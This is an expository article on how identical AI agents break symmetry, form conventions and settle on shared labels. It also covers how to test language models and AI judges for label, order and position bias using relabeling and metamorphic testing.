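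If two agents are identical, an equivariant rule, meaning one that satisfies f(gx) = g f(x), can only give a fixed answer that assigns them the same task. To see why, let x be the problem and let g swap the agents' names. Because the agents are identical, the swap leaves the problem unchanged, so gx = x. It follows that f(x) = g f(x), so the swap must leave the answer unchanged too. But the swap turns "agent 1 takes A and agent 2 takes B" into "agent 2 takes A and agent 1 takes B", so the rule can't give that answer.

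An orchestrator that divides two tasks between two identical agents has the same problem, so it has to use their labels or choose at random. Using the labels does no harm here, since either agent would do either task equally well.

Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, trace this limit to a 1980 paper by the computer scientist Dana Angluin on networks of identical processors. The standard example is leader election, in which the processors must choose exactly one of themselves as leader. Suppose they stand in a ring, start in the same state and run the same fixed program in step. Each sends and receives the same messages as the others, so they are all still in the same state after every step, and if one declares itself leader, they all do. No fixed program can avoid this, however long it runs. If the processors have different ID numbers, they can easily solve the problem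 by comparing numbers and letting the highest one lead.

Language models show the same difference between matching and splitting. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had copies of 13 models play one-round games without communication and told them that the other player was the same model. They scored the results from −1 (the worst possible outcome) to 1 (the best), with 0 as a game-theoretic benchmark for players who can't coordinate. Several small open models did well when the copies had to choose the same action, but when the copies had to choose different actions, these models scored below −0.5, which is worse than they would have done by tossing coins.

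Two commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did much better at choosing different actions. The researchers queried the copies as Player 1 and Player 2, so the stronger models may have used these numbers to decide which copy took which action, but they didn't test this.

### How far chance can take them

Agents can also divide the work by choosing tasks at random. Suppose four agents each pick one of four tasks at the same time. There are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 possible combinations. The agents all pick different tasks in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 of them, because the first agent can have any of the four tasks, the next any of the remaining three, and so on. If every combination is equally likely, the agents cover all four tasks with probability 24/256, or about 9 percent.

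That is the best case. Yuan and colleagues prove that when N agents choose independently among K tasks with the same probabilities, the chance that they all differ is at most

(1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K) … (1 − (N − 1)/K).

Agents reach this limit only if they are equally likely to choose each task. A shared preference makes collisions more common. Two agents facing two tasks choose different ones half the time if each tosses a fair coin, but only 32 percent of the time if each picks the first task with 80 percent probability. So the position bias that distorts tests and hiring decisions also makes it harder for agents to spread out across tasks.

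The limit holds for any model, prompt or temperature, as long as the agents share one set of probabilities. Agents that need to choose the same task face no such limit, because they always match if they all choose it with probability 1.

Agents can try again after a collision, but the four agents above would need about 11 rounds on average if they started over after each failure. If they can exchange messages, they can divide the work faster by giving themselves random labels. Each draws a number between 1 and 1,000,000 and sends it to the others, and the one with the lowest number takes the first task. The probability that any two of the four draw the same number is about 6 in a million.

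### A label needs a rule for using it

Yuan and colleagues tested language models on a task that isolates this problem. Two agents must collect eight targets, such as coloured balls, within ten steps. They see the same scene, choose at the same moment and can't send messages. In some episodes a target counts only if exactly one agent picks it, so the agents have to choose different targets. In others it counts only if both pick it at the same time, and in mixed episodes some targets need one agent and others need both.

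The researchers called one agent Leader and the other Follower. With only these titles to distinguish them, copies of Qwen3.5-35B, an open model, running at temperature 0 completed none of the episodes in which they had to split up, the same as with identical prompts. The titles made the prompts different but didn't assign each agent a ball, so both agents went for the same one. After each collision they revised their choices in the same way and collided again.

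A common remedy, which researchers call theory of mind, is to have each agent predict what the other will do and respond to that. But an agent that predicts a copy of itself mostly repeats its own reasoning. If both expect the other to take the red ball, both may take the blue one. The agents predicted their partner's choice correctly more than 90 percent of the time when they had to make the same choice, but only about 30 percent of the time when they had to make different ones.

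Yuan and colleagues instead had each agent work through three steps before acting:

1. Decide whether the roles and the scene already give each agent its own share of the work.
2. Decide whether each target needs one agent, several at once, or several in turn.
3. Work out a division for the whole team and take the part that goes with its own role.

For example, both agents can put the remaining balls in the same order, and then Leader works through one half and Follower through the other. The table shows the percentage of episodes that the agents completed at temperature 0.7, where random sampling can also lead them to different choices. All the agents in the table had these titles.

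| Method | Split up | Match | Mixed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the most useful action | 40.7 | 96.7 | 56.7 | 64.7 |
| Predict the partner | 72.7 | 86.7 | 54.0 | 71.1 |
| Reason from role and scene | 99.3 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 99.6 |

The rise from 71.1 to 99.6 percent is therefore a gain over agents that predict each other, not over titles alone. With the new method, three other open models also completed at least 98 percent of episodes on average.

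The label was still necessary. The researchers kept the three steps and changed only how the prompt distinguished the agents. These are the results for episodes in which the agents had to split up:

| What distinguished the agents | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.7% | 12.7% |
| A0 and A1 | 92.7% | 99.3% |
| Leader and Follower | 100.0% | 99.3% |

When the agents had to divide the work, labeling them A0 and A1 raised their success rate from almost zero to over 90 percent, even though the labels don't specify who should do what. When the agents had to match, they succeeded every time, even with nothing to distinguish them.

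The agents' shared instructions told them to put the targets in a standard order and divide them by role, so the division was partly a convention fixed in advance. But an agent with these instructions also completed 97.3 percent of episodes with a partner that had only been told to choose the most useful action, so the method doesn't depend on both agents having the same instructions.

### The lever game

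Matching can also be hard, because the agents need a way to single out one option. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate this with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever without talking. If they pull the same one, both get its reward, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers pay 1 and the other pays 0.9.

If both players could see the same numbers on the levers, they might both choose lever 1. Hu and colleagues assume the players share no labels, so one player's lever 1 may be the other's lever 7. The nine levers that pay 1 are then indistinguishable, and two players who choose among them match one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11. Two players who pull the odd lever always match and get 0.9, so it is their best choice even though the other levers pay more.

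Developers often train agents by self-play, in which an agent learns by playing with copies of itself. In the lever game, self-play settles on one of the nine levers and earns 1 every time. A second agent trained separately will probably settle on a different lever. Hu and colleagues found that separately trained agents failed completely when paired with one another, despite perfect scores in training.

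Their alternative, other-play, trains an agent to do well with a partner that uses the same strategy under scrambled labels. Let π¹ and π² be the two players' strategies and J the expected reward. Self-play looks for the strategies with the highest J(π¹, π²). Other-play looks for those with the highest

average over φ of J(π¹, φ(π²)),

where φ runs over every relabeling that leaves the game unchanged. In the lever game, these are all the ways of shuffling the nine equal levers among themselves.

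Suppose a strategy pulls the odd lever with probability q and one of the others with probability 1 − q. Both players pull the odd lever with probability q². Both choose from the other nine with probability (1 − q)², and after the shuffle they match in one of nine such cases. The average reward is

0.9q² + (1 − q)²/9.

This is 0.11 at q = 0, 0.25 at q = 0.5 and 0.9 at q = 1, so other-play always pulls the odd lever. Agents that Hu and colleagues trained separately this way did score 0.9 when paired with one another. The method also raised the scores of separately trained agents playing together in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own.

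### Ties that other-play can't break

Hu and colleagues argued that other-play is the best method two developers could agree on if they share no labels. Treutlein and colleagues showed that this isn't always true, because several strategies can tie for the highest other-play score and still fail when paired with one another.

A tie between equally good rules can arise even in a game where two players try to pull the same one of two identical levers in each of two rounds. The players see each other's choice after the first round. If they happened to match, they can now tell the levers apart, because they have just pulled one of them. They will match again if both follow the rule "pull the same lever again" or if both follow "switch to the other lever", and neither rule needs labels. But they will fail to match if one stays and the other switches, and nothing in the game favours either rule.

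Treutlein and colleagues repaired the method by adding a tie-break, a function that ranks the tied strategies so that everyone trained with it picks the same one. They proved that the repaired method is optimal for players without shared labels. But the tie-break is itself an arbitrary choice that developers have to agree on beforehand, and the research was meant to avoid such agreements. They therefore concluded that Hu and colleagues' definition of the problem didn't capture that aim. They suggested allowing developers to agree on general ideas for a training method, but not on code, settings or random seeds.

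Even so, training against relabeled partners, as other-play does, removes many arbitrary habits. Robots that learn to avoid collisions through self-play will each learn to swerve left or right, and two from separate training runs will crash half the time. Slowing down instead takes slightly longer but doesn't depend on which side the other robot has learned.

### Conventions that only seem natural

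Language models read descriptions in words, so they nearly always have names to work with. Hayler and colleagues tested whether models use them well in a game called Cat and Dog, which has two players, Alice and Bob, and one shared reward. Alice sees either a cat or a dog behind a wall, and Bob has to guess which it is. Alice has four options:

- end the game for a reward of 1
- remove the wall, which costs 5 but lets Bob see the animal
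- turn on a light on Bob's side, free of charge
- leave the light off, also free of charge

Bob can then decline to guess for 0.5, or guess for a reward of 10 if right and −10 if wrong.

If the players could agree beforehand that a lit bulb means cat, or that it means dog, they would earn 10 every time, but they have no chance to agree. Removing the wall always earns 10 − 5 = 5. If Bob always guesses, and reads the light as Alice intended with probability p, signalling earns 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 on average. This exceeds 5 only if p is above 75 percent, and a stranger has no reason to prefer either reading of the light.

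Many models signalled anyway. As Alice, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that neither meaning was inherently better, then chose a lit bulb for cat as the usual choice. GPT-5.2, as Bob, called a lit bulb for dog the natural convention and guessed wrong. Gemini did well with copies of itself because it always used the same code. Grok 4.1 Fast and two other models turned on the light for both animals, so Bob could learn nothing from it.

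More capable models weren't reliably better. Qwen3-14B, a small model, nearly always removed the wall, while the far larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking always turned on the light. Among more recent models, GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall in only 6 to 11 percent of runs, depending on how much it reasoned. Claude Opus 5 never removed it at low reasoning effort but removed it in 74 percent of runs at high effort.

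Hayler and colleagues also relabeled the game without changing its rewards. When they replaced "on" and "off" with a red and a blue light, the GPT models removed the wall more often, while Qwen3-14B and another small model removed it less often. Translating the text into German also changed several models' choices. In another version, they told the models that the partner was an identical copy, which would help a model with a fixed idea of the natural convention. GPT-5.2 then removed the wall in about 5 percent of runs instead of 75, and turned on the light whichever animal it saw.

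The researchers also had models write a program that played both roles, then paired Alice from one program with Bob from another. These programs often relied on alphabetical order, which puts cat before dog. But some paired the cat with "on", while others treated off and on as 0 and 1 and paired the cat with "off". Alphabetical order also depends on the language, since the German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

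Sometimes the names do help. In a card game with the same kind of choice, a safe strategy earned 8 and either of two conventions earned 10. The cards were numbered 1 and 2, and the useful signals were the letters A and C. Programs by different models averaged 9.5 because almost every model matched the letters to the numbers in the same way, A with 1 and C with 2. A method that ignored names, such as other-play, would have earned only 8.

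Arbitrary labels can also get in the way of a good solution. In another game, the players tried to choose the same lever. One lever gave a slightly higher reward than the others, and another had a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 favoured the arrow in all six runs and Gemini 3 Pro favoured the higher reward, so programs written by the two models would often choose different levers.

### Should agents avoid arbitrary conventions?

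Developers who can't agree on a strategy for every game might still agree on general advice. Hayler and colleagues wrote a short set of principles for the prompt, telling agents to avoid any signal they could replace with an equally good one and any division of roles they could reverse.

This worked very well in Cat and Dog, where four models from different developers removed the wall in every pairing and earned a reward of 5 every time. The next table shows average rewards when a model played with a copy of itself. In the ten-round game, levers replaced the animals, and the players could learn from earlier rounds what a signal meant.

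| Game | Model | Without principles | With principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.75 | 5.00 |
| Cat and Dog | GPT-5.2 | 4.50 | 5.00 |
| Ten-round version | Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.80 | 50.00 |
| Ten-round version | GPT-5.2 | 82.71 | 50.00 |

The principles roughly halved Grok's reward in the ten-round game. Without them, the agents usually formed a convention in the early rounds and used it afterwards, but with them, the agents gave up reward for the safe option in all ten rounds. The failure rate fell from 4 percent to zero for Grok and from 16 percent to zero for GPT-5.2, so a developer who cares mainly about avoiding disasters might accept the lower reward. In the card game with letters and numbers, the principles lowered the average from 9.5 to 7.1, which is worse than the safe strategy.

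Advice against reversible roles is especially risky when agents have to divide the work. In one game, two agents must cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it for more than one turn in a row. One has to wait, and it doesn't matter which. With the principles, Grok's failure rate rose from 14 to 30 percent because each agent waited for the other to go first, much as the two Waymo cars did. Its average score still improved, because a collapse lowers the score far more than waiting does.

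Yuan and colleagues tried the same principles on their ball-collecting task. Agents using the principles succeeded more often than agents that simply chose the most useful action when they had to split up (57.3 versus 40.7 percent), but less often when they had to match (66.7 versus 96.7 percent) and in mixed episodes (36.0 versus 56.7 percent). The agents using the principles kept rejecting workable plans because the opposite plan would have worked equally well.

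Less strict wording may avoid some of this. Hayler and colleagues also had a program search for better principles. The program's version advised agents to prefer actions that still make sense if the partner interprets the situation differently, and Grok did better with it than with the handwritten version.

### Focal points and the top of the list

People often make the same choice without agreeing beforehand by picking a focal point, an option that stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling made the idea famous by asking where you would meet a friend in New York if you couldn't contact each other. A focal point depends on names and shared associations, which other-play is designed not to use.

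In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues gave more than 20 models questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each question offered a short list of options, and the players earned points only if they chose the same one. The researchers' score was the probability that two randomly chosen players agree, multiplied by the number of options. With five options, random choices score about 1 and complete agreement scores 5.

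People did clearly better on the Nottingham questions than a pool of models from different developers. The gap disappeared when the models came from a single family, with averages of 2.50 for Llama models, 2.14 for Qwen models and 2.18 for people. Agents from one developer may therefore coordinate well when tested together but less well when they meet other companies' agents.

Asked to match a partner's choice from five times of the week, people overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models mostly split between two answers. When the prompt told the models to answer as someone from Nottingham paired with another local, they nearly all chose Saturday night too, and scored 4.74.

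In the other question, the options were Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. Most people chose Florida, probably because it is the most famous. The models tended to choose whichever place came first in the list. Telling them to think like a local didn't help, but when they were advised to choose the option most unlike the others, they chose Ontario, the only one in Canada. The models then matched one another about as well as people did, but a model that chose Ontario would not have matched a human partner who chose Florida.

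More reasoning didn't improve the models' scores. GPT-oss-120B often wrote long arguments about which option would stand out, then chose the first one listed. Models often explained that another model would probably choose the first option too. This is a reasonable guess about a partner with the same position bias, but it only helps if both see the options in the same order, and Aharon and colleagues shuffled the options between runs.

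Yuan and colleagues measured how much success in a ball-collecting task depends on agents seeing the targets in the same order. When agents had to choose the same target, those that picked the most useful action succeeded in 96.7 percent of episodes with a shared order and 0.7 percent with different orders. When they had to choose different targets, giving each agent a different order raised success from 40.7 to 92.0 percent, because each agent started at the top of its own list.

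The agents that reasoned from role and scene still matched in 92.0 percent of episodes where their lists differed. They usually sorted the targets by name, which gave both agents the same order again.

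## How does a group of agents settle on one label?

When agents have only one chance to match, they have to guess which option stands out. If they meet repeatedly, they can also learn from their earlier partners' choices, and the whole group may come to use the same label without anyone proposing it. Researchers study this process with the naming game.

### The rules, and five meetings by hand

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, first posted in 2024, had language models play the game, usually in groups of 24 copies of one model. Each meeting has four steps:

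1. The software picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent sees a list of names, usually single letters, in its own shuffled order. It picks one without knowing the other's choice.
3. If the names match, both agents gain 100 points. Otherwise both lose 50.
4. Each agent remembers both choices and the result, but only for its own last five meetings.

The prompt tells the agent to maximise its own points in a game with one partner. It doesn't mention a group, and the agent gets no reward for group-wide agreement.

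Flint Ashery and colleagues measured how Llama 3.1 70B chooses between the names Q and M after its first few meetings. The example below uses their measurements to follow four agents. The first two meetings are one possible start, and after that each agent makes its most likely choice.

| Meeting | Agents | What they remember | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | Nothing, so Q and M are about equally likely | Q and M, no match |
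| 2 | 3 and 4 | Nothing | M and M, match |
| 3 | 1 and 3 | Agent 1 failed with Q (now picks M 95% of the time). Agent 3 succeeded with M (picks M 99%). | M and M, match |
| 4 | 2 and 4 | Agent 2 failed with M (now picks Q 99.5%). Agent 4 succeeded with M (picks M 99%). | Q and M, no match |
| 5 | 1 and 2 | Agent 1 failed with Q, then succeeded with M (picks M almost always). Agent 2 failed with M, then with Q (picks M 85%). | M and M, match |

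Three of the four agents have just succeeded with M. Agent 4 has just failed with it and has an 84 percent chance of picking Q next, but its next partner will probably pick M and move it back toward M. The agents mostly repeat a name that worked and otherwise copy their last partner, which is enough to spread one name through the group.

### Some names win too often

The researchers tested the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, along with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ten letters to choose from, groups of each model settled on a single name, and all but the Llama 2 groups did so within about 15 rounds of meetings. Llama 3 groups also settled on one name when they had 200 agents, and when they could choose from all 26 letters.

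Some of the ten letters won much more often than the roughly one time in ten expected if the letters were interchangeable. One reason is that individual agents already favor some labels. When Llama 3 agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, most picked A from the start, and the groups settled on A.

But groups also favoured certain names when individual agents did not. The next table compares the first choices of agents with no memory, across thousands of trials, with the outcomes of 40 groups per model.

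| Model | New agents choosing M over Q | Groups settling on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

None of the percentages differs significantly from 50. The evidence for a group bias is very strong for the Llama models but weak for Claude. Claude's groups split 26 to 14, and 40 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about once in 12 tries. The bias also depends on the names. Llama 3 groups chose X over Y and Alice over Bob 40 times out of 40, but they chose F over J only 24 times, which could easily be chance.

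### How meetings create a bias

An agent is equivariant if swapping the letters Q and M throughout any history exactly swaps how it treats them. Llama 3.1 passes this test before its first meeting but fails it after two meetings. The table shows how often it switches from the name it just used to its partner's.

| Last two meetings | Leaves Q for M | Leaves M for Q |
|---|---|---|
| Failed with one name, then with the other | 84.8% | 45.1% |
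| Succeeded with a name, then failed with it | 93.6% | 84.1% |

In both rows, the model is more likely to switch away from Q than from M. Averaged over the eight most likely histories, its probability of choosing M in the third meeting is 56.3 percent. This bias toward M then grows, because M matches more often as more agents use it, and agents nearly always repeat a name that has just matched.

Each agent has a bias, but it appears only once the agent has a history, so it isn't quite right that unbiased agents form a biased group. The bias can appear without instruction training. Given two random strings, the base version of Llama 3.1 chose one of them 50.6 percent of the time in the first meeting and 63.0 percent in the second.

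### Overturning a settled name

The researchers then started groups with every agent remembering only one name, and added committed agents that always used the other name. If there were enough committed agents, the whole group switched to that name. The table shows how many it took.

| Model | Group size | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
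| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Llama 3.1 groups that started on Q drifted to M without any committed agents. Overturning M in Llama 2 groups took 16 committed agents, who were no longer a minority. These thresholds are rough because each experiment had ten runs, or three for Llama 3, and for most models the group had to switch within 30 rounds.

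For comparison, *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) describes an experiment with 194 people in ten groups. Researchers added bots to the groups as a committed minority of 15 to 35 percent. Flint Ashery and colleagues put the human threshold at 25 percent.

The share of committed agents needed to overturn a name also depends on their position in the network. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated networks of 10,000 agents in which a few had far more partners than the rest. The median share needed was 3 percent when the committed agents had the most partners, 16 percent when they were placed at random and 35 percent when they had the fewest.

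### Are the models repeating what they have read?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may recognise the game and reproduce results from their training data. Data leakage means that a model's training data included the material used to test it. They showed the game's instructions to 14 models, ten times each. Most recognised a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a choice after a success. Fewer predicted that play would converge on one choice.

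The original researchers responded in June 2025 with *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. They asked models whether they were playing with one player or a whole population, and the models always answered one player. The standard advice for a game with one partner is to stay with the first name that works. If agents followed this rigidly in a group, different pairs would get stuck on different names. The researchers also point out that the rewards treat all names alike, so recognising the game gives an agent no reason to prefer M to Q.

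Barrie and Törnberg's test makes it plausible that the models learned from their training data to repeat a successful choice, but it doesn't explain why the groups settle on M. Given the reply, it is unlikely that the models memorised the outcome, but their uneven treatment of Q and M could still come from training. The reply's argument from committed minorities is less convincing, because an agent that had read about coordination games and learned to match its recent partners would also switch once enough of them used another name.

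Barrie and Törnberg also argue that the software makes agreement trivial. In the classic naming game, each agent keeps a list of words, and after a match both agents delete every word except the matching one (De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues, 2026, *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*). Barrie and Törnberg found such a rule in the 2025 study's code, and the reply defends it as a standard part of the game. But agreement doesn't depend on the rule, because groups also settled on one label in a 2026 follow-up whose agents only added each new meeting to their memory and dropped the oldest.

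Anagnou and Salge (2026) argue more narrowly, in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, that the agents' matching is unsurprising because the researchers told them to maximise points and gave them points for matching. The experiment therefore can't show which conventions agents would form when nobody scores them.

### What changes as the group grows

The follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), covers groups of two to tens of thousands of agents. The researchers used four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B) and 11 word pairs, such as "her" and "his".

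Running a model for every choice in such large groups would take too much computation, so the researchers recorded each model's word probabilities for every possible memory and simulated the agents from that table. With two words, each meeting has four possible outcomes, so an agent that remembers up to five meetings can have 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 different memories. The paper's 2025 preprint reports a check of 64 table entries for Phi-4, in which 4 differed significantly from the model's live answers, about as many as chance would produce.

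Interaction changed the preferences of single agents in three ways:

- It magnified them. New GPT-4o and Llama agents leaned towards "Mexican" over "American", and groups of 24 chose "Mexican" more often still.
- It created them. New GPT-4o agents had no preference between "White" and "African", but groups favoured "African".
- It reversed them. New Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay".

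The agents had points to win but no information about people, so these outcomes are weak evidence of how the models would treat anyone. The outcomes also varied by model, even when new agents had nearly the same tendencies. This happened with the labels "her" and "his", where groups of QwQ-32B and Phi-4 agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his".

Larger groups were more predictable. These are the results for GPT-4o with "White" and "African":

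| Agents in the group | Groups settling on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

A few lucky early matches can decide which label a small group settles on, but in a large group luck averages out and a slight bias towards one label prevails. Similarly, a coin that lands heads 55 percent of the time has a 57 percent chance of landing mostly heads in three tosses, but a 99.9 percent chance in 1,001.

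For very large groups, Flint and colleagues replace chance with an equation. Let xₖ be the share of agents with memory k, and Pₖ(i, j) the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. Then

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j).

The first term counts agents whose memory k is replaced at their next meeting, and the sum counts agents who leave a meeting with memory k. Every group starts with empty memories, so under this equation all large groups of the same model follow the same path to the same word. Agreement on the other word may also be stable, but a large group that starts with empty memories never reaches it.

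The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents, for Llama with "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for QwQ-32B with "Black" and "White". Anagnou and Salge argue that above this size the shared word is no longer an arbitrary convention, because repeating the process can't produce a different one. Large Llama groups never settled for two word pairs, "old"/"young" and "less"/"more".

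### Why testing one agent isn't enough

A developer who asks a new agent to choose between two labels tests only one of its 1,365 possible memories. The agent may show no preference, or it may prefer the label that a group of the same agents will not choose. Flint and colleagues could predict the groups' behaviour from single agents, but they needed the complete table covering all the memories, the size of the group and the rule for who meets whom.

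Changing only who meets whom can reverse the result. Passaro and colleagues used the same tables for GPT-4o with "she" and "he". When any agent could meet any other, groups of 10,000 always settled on "she". When each agent had only four fixed partners, 95 percent of the groups settled on "he". Such reversals were rare. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs in every network.

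Groups with fixed partners may also keep using several names. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) studied groups of 16 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents, each with three fixed partners and ten letters to choose from. New agents showed no detectable preference among the letters. After 200 meetings, only a minority of groups had settled on one letter. Groups whose agents had longer memories kept more letters in use, apparently because the agents kept responding to outdated choices.

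*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how agents respond to their group's overall opinion. As groups grew from 20 to 500 agents, their built-in lean towards one option tended to shrink, while the majority's influence stayed the same or grew. In a large group, the opinion that most agents start with may therefore matter more than any preference a developer could find by testing one agent.

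## How can one test whether a decision depends on labels?

Most of the experiments described so far follow the same procedure, which anyone who can run a model several times can use. Suppose a company has a model judge pairs of summaries headed "Assistant A" and "Assistant B".

1. List every label the model sees. Besides the headings, these might include the order of the summaries, file names and ID numbers.
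2. Decide which labels are arbitrary, and write down why. The order is arbitrary if a program shuffled the summaries, but not if an editor put the better one first.
3. Make relabeled copies of each case. Change the label everywhere it appears, including in the instructions, and change nothing else.
4. Run each copy in a new conversation, so that the model can't see its earlier answer. Run the original prompt a second time as well.
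5. Translate the answers from labels back to the underlying things. If a summary was A in the original and B in the copy, the answers "A" and "B" both refer to it.
6. Count how often the choice changed and in which direction, and compare this with how often it changed when the prompt was only repeated.

Step 5 undoes the relabeling g. An equivariant model satisfies f(gx) = g f(x), so reversing g in the second answer should recover the first, that is, g⁻¹ f(gx) = f(x).

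Unreadable answers need to be counted separately, because one version of the prompt may produce more of them than another. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) used AI judges to compare models' answers. In a pilot study, the software couldn't read the format of about 24 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts.

### Testing without an answer key

None of these steps requires knowing the correct answer. The method is called metamorphic testing, and Spiess and colleagues used it on Python functions. According to *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed it in 1998 for programs whose output is hard to check.

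*Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that calculates sines. Few people know the sine of 1, but it must equal the sine of π − 1. If the program returns two clearly different numbers, at least one is wrong. A tester can apply the same rule to any number of inputs. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni used 36 such rules to run about 560,000 tests on three language models in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025).

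A model can pass such a test and still choose its answers for the wrong reason. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, models answered some legal questions correctly when shown only the options, and reordering the options did not prevent this.

### Which orders to try

With two options, swapping them covers every possible order. With longer lists, the tester has to choose between the designs that *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks* (2025) describes. The table shows how many versions of each question each design needs.

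| Options | Original and reverse | Rotations | All orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 24 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 120 |
| 10 | 2 | 10 | 3,628,800 |

Reversing the list takes the least compute, but it leaves the third option in the same place in a list of five. Rotation puts every option in every position, so four options appear as 1234, 4123, 3412 and 2341. But option 2 comes right after option 1 in every order except 2341, so rotation can miss effects that depend on which options are next to each other.

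Ok and colleagues measured what rotation misses by running several open models on four-option questions in all 24 orders. On average, the models changed their answer on 37.7 percent of questions across the four rotations and on 47.2 percent across all 24 orders. Both methods ranked the models almost identically, so rotation is good enough for comparing models. It is less reliable for showing that the answer to a particular question doesn't depend on order. For about one in ten questions with a stable answer under rotation, the answer changed under another balanced set of four orders.

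For long lists, researchers can test a random sample of the possible orders. *Maya a1* used 24 random orders for a question with 12 options, which has about 479 million possible orders. Such a sample can only understate how many answers would change, because an untried order may change an answer that seemed stable. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) also found that sensitivity to order grew with the number of options and over the steps of a longer task. A test of single short choices may therefore make an agent look more reliable than it is.

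### Telling the letter from the place

Because an ordinary list ties each letter to a place, moving the correct answer from A to D can't separate the two effects, as *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges about its own test. The solution is to vary letter and place independently. For the question of whether the Danube or the Ural is longer, this takes four versions:

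| First line | Second line | Always picks the first line | Always answers A | Knows the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Danube | B. Ural | Danube | Danube | Danube |
| A. Ural | B. Danube | Ural | Ural | Danube |
| B. Danube | A. Ural | Danube | Ural | Danube |
| B. Ural | A. Danube | Ural | Danube | Danube |

Only the last two versions can distinguish a model that always picks the first line from one that always answers A. With four options, a researcher can rotate the options and the letters separately to get 4 × 4 = 16 versions, in which each option appears once in every combination of position and letter.

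*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) used four versions of the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire with 62 statements and four possible answers to each, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". With the standard layout, a model that always chose the first answer would score 4.36 towards the authoritarian end of a scale from −10 to 10. Its average score over the four versions would be zero. A model that agreed with every statement could still average far from zero, because its answers would depend on the wording of the options rather than their letters or positions.

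A model may react to a list that starts with B because it looks odd. *ABCD* (Nowak, Cadet and Chin, 2026) avoided this problem by putting a dash in front of every option and having the models write out the answer in full. The method was tried on questions made of random words, where the "correct" answer is also random, so a model should be right 25 percent of the time.

The researchers included five solved examples in the prompt and moved their correct answers to the same position as in the test question, so the models could copy the pattern. Some models scored above 95 percent when the options were labeled with letters. With dashes instead, several fell close to 25 percent, but others still scored about 50. A tester who includes examples should therefore spread their correct answers evenly across the positions.

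### Separating a lean from noise

Suppose an AI judge compares 200 pairs of summaries in both orders and never declares a tie. For 164 pairs, it picks the same summary both times. For the other 36, it picks whichever summary comes first both times in 30 pairs and whichever comes second both times in 6.

If the judge favoured neither place, each of these 36 contradictions would be equally likely to go either way, like a fair coin toss. The expected number favouring first place would be 36/2 = 18, with a standard deviation of √(36 × ½ × ½) = 3. The actual number, 30, is four standard deviations higher. A set of 36 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 30 to 6 only about once in 14,000 tries, so the judge almost certainly favours first place.

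Suppose the judge also picks different winners on 7 percent of pairs, or about 14 in 200, when the identical prompt is repeated. A judge with no position bias picks summary X with the same probability, p, in either order. Two identical prompts then give different winners with probability 2p(1 − p). When the summaries swap places, the judge picks the first position both times with probability p(1 − p) and the second position both times with the same probability. The total is again 2p(1 − p), so noise alone would produce about 14 contradictions, 7 for each position.

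| | First place twice | Second place twice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 30 | 6 | 36 |
| Expected from noise | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| Difference | 23 | −1 | 22 |

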